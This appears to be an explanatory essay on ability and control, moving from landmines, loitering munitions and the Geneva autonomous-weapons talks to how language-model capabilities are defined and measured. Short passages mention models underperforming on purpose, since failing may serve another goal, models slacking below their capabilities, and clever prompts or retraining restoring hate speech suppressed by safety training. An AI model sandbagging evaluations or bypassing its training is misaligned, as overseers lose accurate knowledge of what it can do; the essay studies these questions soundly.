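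Mandelkern's argument covers only specific abilities. One lucky throw does not show that Susie can generally hit bullseyes, and Mandelkern thinks that general ability very plausibly involves control. For specific abilities, the evidence about the word "able" is good. That evidence does not make control less important, because people can still ask whether someone had the intentional ability to do something, which means being able to do it on purpose and not merely by luck. If a small child points a loaded pistol at a window, fires and happens to hit it, then the child was able to hit the window in Mandelkern's sense, but anyone deciding how much to blame the child would want to know how much control the child had.

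## A weapon that selects its own target

Unlike the child with the pistol, a soldier who buries a landmine doesn't pull a trigger, and may be asleep in another country when someone steps on it. An anti-personnel mine typically explodes when enough weight presses on a plate near its top, so the victim sets it off. The 1997 treaty that bans these mines defines them as mines that explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which excludes ones that a soldier sets off by remote control.

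A loitering munition is a small aircraft with an explosive charge. It circles over an area until there is a target to attack, then dives into it and explodes. With many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target, but with some, software can pick it after launch. In that case, as with the mine, no operator fires the weapon at the moment of attack, but the munition also seems to choose its victim.

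### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known case comes from the Libyan civil war. In 2020 the Tripoli government drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that weighs about seven kilograms. According to the panel, these weapons could attack targets without a data link to an operator.

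The panel's report gave good grounds for thinking that the Tripoli government's side had Kargu-2s and used them. It did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or say that one had killed anybody, though many newspapers took it to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The remark about data links describes what the weapons could do, and would be true even if an operator had picked every target by video. STM, the manufacturer, later said that a Kargu cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. STM has an obvious interest in saying this, but nothing in the report refutes it.

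The panel had reported that the weapon had a technical capacity, but readers thought it had reported that the capacity was used. It would be hard to find out which mode the operators used, because a munition that blows itself up leaves little evidence of whether a person or a program picked the target.

### Where the trigger has gone

Suppose an officer launches a munition that works without an operator. The officer sets it to attack military trucks in a particular valley for the next half hour. Its camera takes pictures of the valley, and a classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, scores each object in them. The score reflects how closely the object resembles the military trucks in the program's training images. If an object inside the valley scores above a certain threshold, the munition dives at it.

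The immediate trigger is therefore a number passing a threshold. Launching the munition is like switching off a pistol's safety catch. It removes a mask, but the surroundings must still supply the trigger, so nothing explodes if no truck comes. Arming a mine does the same. In this respect the munition is closer to the mine than to a remotely operated drone, whose operator decides when to attack, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* explains. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) quotes a description that fits both the munition and the mine, in which the user "does not choose, or even know," the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

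A mine and a munition that selects its own target differ mainly in what sets them off. Any sufficient weight sets off a mine, whether a soldier's, a child's or a cow's. The munition's classifier narrows this condition, much as a tab on a pistol's trigger does, and makes the weapon more discriminating, but nobody may be able to say exactly what the narrower condition is. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, gives the example of a classifier that engineers train to recognise fighters with rifles. It may have learned to pick out people holding long, thin objects instead, so the weapon may attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Someone who launches the munition may therefore know neither what will set it off nor who will come along, whereas someone who lays a mine knows at least the first.

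The trigger can also be spread across several machines. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes networks in which one sensor captures an image, a separate program analyses it and a weapon elsewhere attacks. The machine doing each job may change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say in advance which parts make up the weapon.

"Selects" can still describe what the munition does, since people also say that a sieve selects the larger stones. The munition does the same kind of sorting as a gun that will not fire at certain targets, except that a match starts the attack instead of preventing it.

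### Three tests for an artificial agent

Some philosophers think a machine can be an agent without having a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders propose three tests for agency, which the mine and the munition pass to different degrees.

| Test | Landmine | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity: the thing and its surroundings act on each other | Yes | Yes |
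| Autonomy: it can change its state without anything outside prompting the change | No, unless a timer disarms it | Yes, for example by flying a search pattern |
| Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state | No | Only if it goes on learning after launch |

As the entry about the timer shows, autonomy in this sense requires little. Adding a cheap clock to a mine makes it autonomous but brings it no closer to doing anything at will. Adaptability is harder to achieve. The munition's classifier learned from images in a laboratory, but if its engineers locked the program before delivery, nothing that happens over the valley will change its rules.

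Floridi and Sanders add that the answers depend on the level of abstraction, meaning the features of a system that an observer considers. Their example is a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. It looks like a player that improves with experience to someone who sees only its games, but someone who sees the whole mechanism can see that it follows fixed rules for adding and removing beads. Similarly, a soldier hiding from the munition might call it an agent and its engineer might call it a mechanism, and on this view both could be right.

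This is a reasonable way to describe complex systems, but it doesn't help much in deciding whom to blame, since an officer's guilt can't depend on how much of the program an observer has seen. Floridi and Sanders partly allow for this by separating accountability from responsibility. They count an artificial agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil, and as accountable for a harm if it is the source of that harm. People can then repair or delete the machine without having to think that it deserves blame.

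Deborah Johnson rejects this use of "moral agent" in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). Johnson agrees that computer systems, unlike rocks, are not morally neutral, because people design them to behave in certain ways for certain purposes. A full moral evaluation of an attack would have to consider the designers' intentions, the officer's intentions and the munition's behaviour together. This makes the munition a moral entity. But in Johnson's view an agent must also intend to act, and that intention must come from the agent's freedom. A computer does not intend anything in this sense when it produces an output, whatever is going on inside it.

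The appeal to freedom is the weaker part of Johnson's argument. If freedom means an open future, as Steward thinks, then nobody knows whether people have it either. But the argument hardly needs freedom in the munition's case. A score that passes a threshold makes the munition dive, and the munition has no further state of intending to kill anyone. Johnson's category also covers the mine, which people likewise design to hurt someone who is not there yet. Floridi and Sanders offer a useful way of classifying machines, but calling a machine a moral agent suggests more than their tests measure.

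### The responsibility gap

If the munition is not to blame for killing the civilian with the crutch, perhaps nobody is. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that no person can fairly be held responsible, because a machine's behaviour was beyond anyone's control or foresight. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), with an argument about learning machines in general:

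1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to make it behave differently.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because its rules are fixed in advance.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
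4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things that such machines do.

The third premise does not strictly apply to a munition whose program stays the same after delivery, but a version of it does, because nobody may know what rules the training produced. The first premise is harder to defend. An officer who buries mines beside a school cannot predict who will step on them, or when, and can do nothing about it after leaving, yet people readily blame the officer. So responsibility doesn't seem to require control over the details of a harm, provided the person could foresee that kind of harm and chose to risk it.

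In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who could be responsible for the war crime. He argues that the programmers can't be responsible if they warned their customers that the aircraft might attack the wrong people and if its choice came from its own experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer can't be responsible either, because the officer's orders did not determine which target the aircraft chose. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow also holds that fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

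The argument applies only to a machine independent enough to excuse the people around it, but not independent enough to be blamed itself. It is doubtful that any existing munition fits this description. Sparrow's aircraft *decides* to kill prisoners, whereas the munition over the valley mistakes one shape for another, so the comparison with grown-up children fits the aircraft much better. Matthias's version is more relevant to current weapons because it requires only that they be unpredictable.

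The most natural reply to both arguments is that someone decided to launch the munition. Firing a shell blindly into a town is wrong even if the gunner doesn't know whom it will hit. Likewise, not knowing what a classifier will attack is a poor excuse for an officer who was aware of that uncertainty at launch. The officer is therefore responsible for taking the risk, whatever the munition does afterwards.

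Lawyers sometimes appeal instead to command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits this case badly because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and the munition does not commit one. A prosecutor would do better to treat the officer as the attacker and the munition as the means.

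A careful officer might have read the test results, chosen a valley without villages and had no reason to expect the error about crutches. In that case, the designers are the obvious people to question, since they chose the training images and the tests, just as Sig Sauer chose the conditions under which a P320 fires. The Jerusalem Post lists the commander who authorised the weapon, the soldier who configured it and the company that wrote the software as people who might have to answer for a death. A court may well face too many candidates rather than none, each with a small share of the blame.

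But if everyone took reasonable care, one could call the death an accident for which nobody deserves blame, as with some car crashes. A defender of the gap can answer that car makers aren't trying to kill people, and that an army that builds a machine for killing shouldn't be able to call its mistakes bad luck. This is a good argument for making the army pay compensation, and perhaps for not using the weapon, but it doesn't show that a particular person is to blame.

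In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap and argues that responsibility takes several forms. People can attribute an act to someone's character, ask someone to justify it, or hold someone to account with penalties and demands for repair. These practices are flexible, and one can be appropriate when another is not. After the death in the valley, an investigator can demand an explanation from the officer even if the officer did nothing wrong, the army can accept responsibility for putting things right, and engineers can correct the program.

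Tigard is right that the word "gap" makes people sound more helpless than they are. But Sparrow asked whether anyone deserves blame for the killing, and a grieving family could receive an explanation, an apology and compensation without learning of anyone who does. So gaps in blame may sometimes occur, though probably less often than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. How often they occur depends on how much control people keep over their weapons.

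### Control that responds to reasons

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told diplomats in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The most detailed philosophical account of such control adapts a theory about people.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza wanted to explain how Jones could be responsible for a vote he could not avoid. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they imagine a learner driver in a car with dual controls. The learner turns right, but if she had tried to go another way, the instructor would have made the car turn right. The learner steered the car, even though she could not have made it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and argue that responsibility requires it rather than the power to bring about a different result.

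A person has guidance control over an act if the mechanism that led to it, such as ordinary deliberation, is the person's own and is moderately reasons-responsive. The mechanism is the person's own, roughly, if they have come to accept praise and blame for what results from it. To test whether it is moderately reasons-responsive, one keeps the mechanism the same and imagines different reasons. The person must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and there must be at least one situation in which they would act differently because they had enough reason to. Jones passes if his own deliberation would have led him to vote for Bush given a good enough reason. Black's device does not count because it was not part of the mechanism that produced the vote.

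Requiring a different act in only one situation seems too lenient. Alfred Mele objected with the example of Fred, who is so afraid of going outdoors that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. Fred would respond to that one reason, so by this standard he is apparently responsible for staying in on every other day. Requiring a different act in more situations would help with Fred's case, but it would be hard to say how many are enough.

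Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven extended the theory to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). In their account, people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** its behaviour traces back to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and also understands their own moral responsibility for its effects.

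Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. If the officer has good reason to spare ambulances and the munition reliably does so, it can meet the tracking condition with nobody watching. Conversely, an operator who glances at a screen for a second and approves whatever the software proposes may have very little control. The account also explains what is so bad about old mines. The reasons for laying them end with the war, but the mines go on exploding. A munition that flies for half an hour leaves less time for its users' reasons to change, although a ceasefire could still begin while it is in the air.

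It is less clear whose reasons the system should track. A munition that perfectly carried out a murderous officer's wishes would be under human control in the ordinary sense. If only good moral reasons count, this munition fails the tracking condition, and "meaningful control" comes close to meaning "good behaviour". It seems better to say that the officer controlled the munition and used it to commit murder. Control would then help to establish who is responsible, and the law would have to define separately what that person may do.

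A munition that spares ambulances extends its users' ability to hit some things and avoid others, rather than having an ability of its own. It responds to some of the same facts as a conscientious officer would, and it would behave differently if those facts were different. But it responds to the red crosses on the vehicles, not to the reasons for sparing them, which belong to its users. If the enemy were moving ammunition in marked ambulances, an officer who learned of it would have to reconsider whether to spare them, but the munition would keep sparing them until someone changed its settings.

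But serving someone else's reasons does not rule out having an ability. If a car is coming, a guide dog may refuse its owner's command to cross the road. Stopping serves the owner's interest in staying alive, but it is still something the dog does. So the fact that the munition serves its users is not enough to show that it lacks an ability. The dog also has wants of its own, can get distracted by a cat, and uses its eyes for many purposes its trainer never had in mind, whereas the munition's power to recognise trucks has no use except the one in its settings. Tracking reasons makes the munition a better tool, and nothing else about it suggests that it exercises a power at will.

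### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have been discussing these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. According to EJIL: Talk!, the elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. The word "capable" makes this a definition by technical capacity. If the UN panel was right about what the Kargu-2 could do, the weapon would fit the definition even if an operator had picked every target in Libya.

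States have found it much harder to agree on what people must control. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". People would have to assess the legal obligations, be able to anticipate the weapon's effects, and limit its targets, area, duration and number of attacks. They would also need a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or it would need a way to disable itself. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, including by learning during use, without human intervention. This rule would have limited how far a weapon could pass Floridi and Sanders's test of adaptability. Under the draft, responsibility also "cannot be transferred to machines", which settles who is legally responsible but not whether a particular person deserves blame.

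The draft left some room for interpretation. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, the officer's settings at launch might be enough. Pakistan's delegation proposed distinguishing judgement from control, according to Hankyoreh 21. Judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on that judgement by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. An officer who can't contact the munition after launch can exercise judgement beforehand but has given up most of this control.

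Negotiators removed many of the safeguards in the final week of talks. A draft from June 2026 had required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons work, and had banned their use where nobody could anticipate and limit the effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had supported both provisions. According to Hankyoreh 21, the adopted text omits both, along with the limit on the number of attacks and the rule against a weapon changing its own mission. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable estimate of the expected harm based on the available information, not advance knowledge of a weapon's effects. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability.

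Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats led the cuts. They also removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI before an attack. States even disagreed about word order. Some wanted "control and human judgement" instead of "human judgement and control", but opponents feared this would let a machine exercise control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control", and to keep the assurance that only a person could change a weapon's targets and mission.

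The treaty's members met again in November to decide what to do with the text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its 2023 policy requires human judgement, but Yu reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it. Russia sees no need for a new standard of control because it holds that existing law already covers these weapons.

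The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted, and any one of them will still be able to block it.

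## A language model asked to add two numbers

The Geneva text defines an autonomous weapon by what it is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Governments and AI companies also want to know what language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text, are able to do. For example, they want to know whether a model could write a convincing phishing email or design a poisonous molecule, and they can't find out from a conversation in which it does neither. A model capability is what a model is able to do, as distinct from what it does on one occasion.

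Suppose someone asks a language model "What is 23 + 34?" and it answers 57. Nobody doubts that today's models can add two-digit numbers, but the example is useful because anyone can check the answer. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin use this example to work out what it means to say that a model can do something, and why a right answer may be poor evidence that it can. They leave open whether models are agents, and think that theories of human ability are useful either way.

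### Competence and performance

A language model has at its core a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. Other software cuts the user's text into tokens and uses the scores to pick an answer. Companies often add hidden instructions and filters that block certain answers. Harding and Sharadin count only the function as the model and treat everything else, including the wording of the question, as background conditions. They admit this is largely a convention. It fits how researchers talk, since they don't say they have changed the model when they reword a question and get better answers.

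Background conditions matter for people too. Kevin, the paper's human example, can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may make mistakes in a dark room, but he still has the ability. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence, and what someone does on a particular occasion performance. A language model often performs much better when the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks it to show its working, and it seems natural to say that its competence was the same all along.

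*Position* (2025), which argues that AI tests need an explicit theory of capability, describes one way to put this into a formula. The question "3 + 4 − 1" takes two skills, addition and subtraction. The chance of a right answer is then

*1 − s for a test-taker who has the skills, and g for one who doesn't,*

where *s* is the chance of a slip and *g* the chance of a lucky guess. If *s* is 5% and *g* is 10%, to take illustrative numbers, a right answer is 9.5 times as likely from a test-taker with the skills as from one without them. A long run of right answers would be very strong evidence. But the formula treats every success without the skills as a guess, and there are much more dependable ways of being right for the wrong reason.

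### Why being reliably right is not enough

Harding and Sharadin think that most AI researchers work with what they call the orthodox view:

*A model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds.*

The word "reliably" excludes luck. The paper describes a hypothetical program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM will occasionally answer 57, but it can't add. The phrase "some background conditions" means that a model may be able to add and still fail when the prompt is badly worded, as Kevin fails in the dark.

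Two recent papers define capability by how regularly a model gets things right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it is above a threshold, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions.

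Kevin could get every vase right without being able to detect forgeries. He might have seen all of these vases before and memorised their labels. Or he might be picking out the shabby vases in a collection where only the forgeries happen to be shabby. Similarly, a model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" can answer correctly just by following the instruction to output 57.

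If a tester put the right answer into the instruction for every sum, a model that could only copy numbers would score 100%. A prompt is a background condition, so there would be conditions in which this model reliably succeeds at addition. The orthodox view would therefore count it as able to add, which nobody would accept.

Real tests have gone wrong in less obvious ways. The paper gives the example of BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as outputting "yes" when the sentences shared enough words, and it did worse on examples that researchers wrote to defeat those shortcuts. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

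### A test for "trying"

To exclude these cases, Harding and Sharadin borrow the "if" from the conditional analysis of human ability:

*A model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following reliably holds: if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, then the model succeeds.*

They say for short that the model "tries" when its output has this kind of explanation. A model can try and fail, because a wrong answer may still be directed at addition.

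They also offer a behavioural test. An output is directed at a task if it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. The table gives the answers one would expect from a model that can add and follows instructions.

| Prompt | Answer | Answer if 23 becomes 24 | Answer if "+" becomes "plus" | Does it try to add? |
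|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | 57 | No, because the numbers make no difference |
| Answer every question with a random number from 50 to 60. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | No, because the answer can change when only the wording does |

For the second prompt, a tester can also directly check the rival explanation that the model is repeating the number it was given. If it is, changing the instruction to "output 61" should change the answer to 61, and replacing "output" with "say" should not affect the answer.

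Testers have to choose changes that alter the correct answer. If someone changes 23 + 34 to 24 + 33, the sum is still 57, so a model that adds perfectly would give the same answer, and its answer would seem not to depend on the numbers.

A more serious problem is that a model that multiplied the numbers would also pass the two-part test. It would answer 782, and its answer would change with the numbers but not with the wording. The definition gives the right result here, because multiplication explains 782 better than addition does, but the test doesn't distinguish the two. Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to look for changes for which rival explanations predict different answers. Changing the question to 24 + 33 is now useful, since the sum stays the same while the product rises to 792.

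They accept that their test has other limits. No behavioural test can separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. Some philosophers think understanding a language and tracking which words occur together could be such a pair. In translation, nearly every change to a sentence matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Researchers may then have to look at the model's internal states.

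### Scoring only the attempts

The definition leads to a procedure for testing models:

1. Decide what counts as success at addition, and write 100 sums.
2. Choose some background conditions, such as the prompt "What is *x* + *y*?"
3. Record the model's answer to each sum.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which answers are attempts at addition, and discard the others.
5. Work out how often the remaining answers are right.

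The tester repeats this under other background conditions. The model can add if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

Here are some illustrative numbers. Of 100 questions, the model tries on 60 and gets 57 of those right, and none of the other 40 answers is correct. Its raw score is 57%, and its score on the questions where it tried is

*57/60 = 95%.*

If the model responded to the other 40 questions with jokes about arithmetic, 95% seems the fairer measure of whether it can add. The two figures also help explain why different prompts help in different ways. On Harding and Sharadin's account, solved examples in the prompt work partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, which would raise the number of attempts above 60. Asking the model to show its working makes each attempt more likely to succeed, which would raise the success rate above 95%.

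However, if the model had tried on all 100 questions, it might have got anywhere from 57 to 97 right. The discarded questions may also have been harder. Perhaps the model tried only on sums like 23 + 34, in which nothing carries to the next column, and never on sums like 27 + 38. Then the 95% would show only that it can add without carrying. If it had tried on just three questions and got them all right, its score of 100% would be very weak evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

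The procedure can also hide mistakes. Suppose a model that is bad at addition answers 55 to "27 + 38" but 65 to "27 plus 38". Its answer depends on the wording, so the test classifies it as not trying and discards the error. A model whose mistakes vary with the wording could get a better score than one that makes the same mistake every time. Reporting both percentages and publishing the discarded answers would help.

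In the extreme case of UNIFORM, the outputs never depend on the question, so the tester discards them all. If we read the definition's "if" as logicians often do, UNIFORM satisfies the definition, because no attempts are left for it to fail. It would follow that UNIFORM can add, which the definition was supposed to rule out. The obvious remedy is to require a reasonable number of attempts.

But a model sometimes makes few attempts because its developers trained it not to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers use their preferences to adjust the model. Models trained this way produce hate speech much less often, but clever prompts or a little retraining can bring it back. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves the capability in place. A filter that blocks the model's output works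 more like the packing around a glass. The model keeps its general capability, but the system that the public uses can't exercise it.

If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, it would seem right to say that the model had lost the capability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is the problem of Larry and the red sweets again. Harding and Sharadin suggest a repair like the one Mandelkern and colleagues made for people. The model has the capability only if it could produce hate speech by trying to do something practically available to it. They measure availability by how likely the model is to output text that counts as doing that thing. A small enough probability would then amount to an inability, though it is hard to say how small.

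### Does a handgun try to fire?

A loaded and cocked pistol seems to pass the two-part test. Whether it fires depends on a relevant factor, the trigger moving back, and not on an irrelevant one, the colour of the grip. It seems to follow that the pistol "tries" to fire and, since it nearly always succeeds, that it is able to fire. Everyone agrees that a pistol has this technical capacity, but it is much stranger to say that it tries to fire.

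Harding and Sharadin could answer that passing the test isn't enough, because the *best* explanation of the output must be that it is directed at the task. The spring and the sear explain the shot completely, and saying that the shot was directed at firing adds no predictions. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, similarly denied that all machines have purposes. They wrote that people may use a gun for a purpose, but that reaching a goal is "not intrinsic to the performance of the gun". They contrasted the gun with a torpedo that seeks its target. On their view, the munition that picks out trucks in a valley would have a purpose in a sense that a pistol doesn't.

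Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to calculate which kind of explanation is better. They describe a "device" by listing which output follows each input, and an "agent" by stating what it optimises. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then compares the two:

*P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]*

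Both descriptions predict the same shots from a pistol, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and watching the pistol gives no reason to favor either description. Anyone who already thought it was a device should still think so.

This deals with the pistol but not a pocket calculator. Listing every sum a calculator can do would take far too long, but "it adds the numbers" predicts all of its answers. If that is the best explanation of what it displays, a calculator tries to add. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and argues that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C can be said to have the goal of doing so. According to the paper, whether such a goal is meaningful depends on a reference point that people choose arbitrarily.

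Harding and Sharadin can accept all of this. They say that their account doesn't depend on whether "trying" is the right word, and that their notion is thinner than the one in the philosophy of action, which often involves the will. A thin notion is enough for their purpose. It distinguishes a model that answers 57 by adding from one that answers 57 because it was instructed to, and anyone who wants to rely on a model's arithmetic needs to know the difference.

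A person who tries to add two numbers could usually have chosen not to. A calculator meets the definition of having a technical capacity although nothing in it resembles deciding whether to add, and a language model could meet it in the same way. The definition therefore explains what it is for a model to have a technical capacity but leaves open whether the model ever chooses to use it.

### Does a model use the capabilities it has?

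Even with a thin notion of trying, one can ask how fully a model uses what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

*(actual score − score for acting at random) / (score with full use of its capabilities − score for acting at random).*

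A model that uses its capabilities fully scores 1, even if those capabilities are poor, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically around a tenth of the block's height, so averaging several measurements gives a better estimate.

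To find out how well the model could do, the researchers first had it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder averages 18 and the model averages 17. The model's goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

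Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, using 30 random set-ups and three to five blocks. Most of the models did not use their capabilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them.

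The researchers asked whether models "slack off", and also checked other explanations. Models often do worse in long conversations, so the researchers led the Gemini models through all the steps of a task in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length did not fully explain their poor performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its capabilities would allow.

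These results show that a model's score on a small task can poorly predict how well it will do the same task as part of a larger one. They don't show that the models were slacking. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to answer briefly and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring patiently, so a model that stops early might be using its capabilities for a different goal. Organising a task is also a separate capability, which measuring one block doesn't test, although judging by the logs, the models nearly always seem to have understood what to do.

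### When the model has the wrong map

A model can also fail because it has misread its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, find its way through mazes drawn in text. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. Behaviour directed at reaching the goal should show this pattern, because none of these changes makes a maze harder.

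The model was worse at ignoring a key. In some mazes the key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model always fetched it and got through. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from text about games that keys usually lead to progress.

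The researchers then trained a small program to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from the model's internal states. The program identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map, and that the model was still moving toward the goal as represented on that map. But two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze, so some of these matches could be chance. The researchers also didn't establish that the map causes the moves, since simple changes to the internal states didn't reliably change what the model did. Arghal and colleagues note that a model might also fail a test deliberately because failing serves some other goal, so a low score can't prove that a capability is missing.

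Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tested more recent models on a longer task. Each model spent 26 simulated weeks ordering stock for an electronics importer. Congested ports, failing suppliers and other problems were hidden, and the model had to infer them from weekly reports and explain its reasoning with every order. The researchers compared its costs with those of two programs. One always topped up the stock to a fixed level and ignored every warning sign. The other read the same reports as the model and used Bayes' rule to estimate what was going wrong. The score is

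*(cost of the simple rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the Bayesian program).*

In one run the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Sonnet a score of 0.26.

| Model | Share of hidden problems it named | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
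| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models were good at detecting problems, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that made no attempt to detect them. In one run, Sonnet correctly reported that the port was congested. Weeks later, it had run out of stock but still ordered nothing by sea, on the grounds that 104 units were already on their way, although the congestion was holding them up. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when a canal closed for two weeks, and paid for far more protection than it needed.

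Each model had only one run per scenario, but the differences in score are much larger than the differences in noticing. The Bayesian program also had the advantage of knowing the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan call the result a gap between knowing and doing, but it may be a gap between two kinds of knowing. Someone who can see that a port is congested may not know how much to order, just as a weak chess player can see a threat and not know how to meet it. If the gap is of this kind, the models lacked a capability rather than failing to use one they had.

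### Knowing when to use a calculator

Knowing is easier to separate from doing when the right action follows almost directly from what the model knows. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a set of buttons that paid out different amounts. A good player tries many buttons before settling on one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then they chose the button that had paid best so far 64% of the time. Further training that rewarded the models for their results narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their choices.

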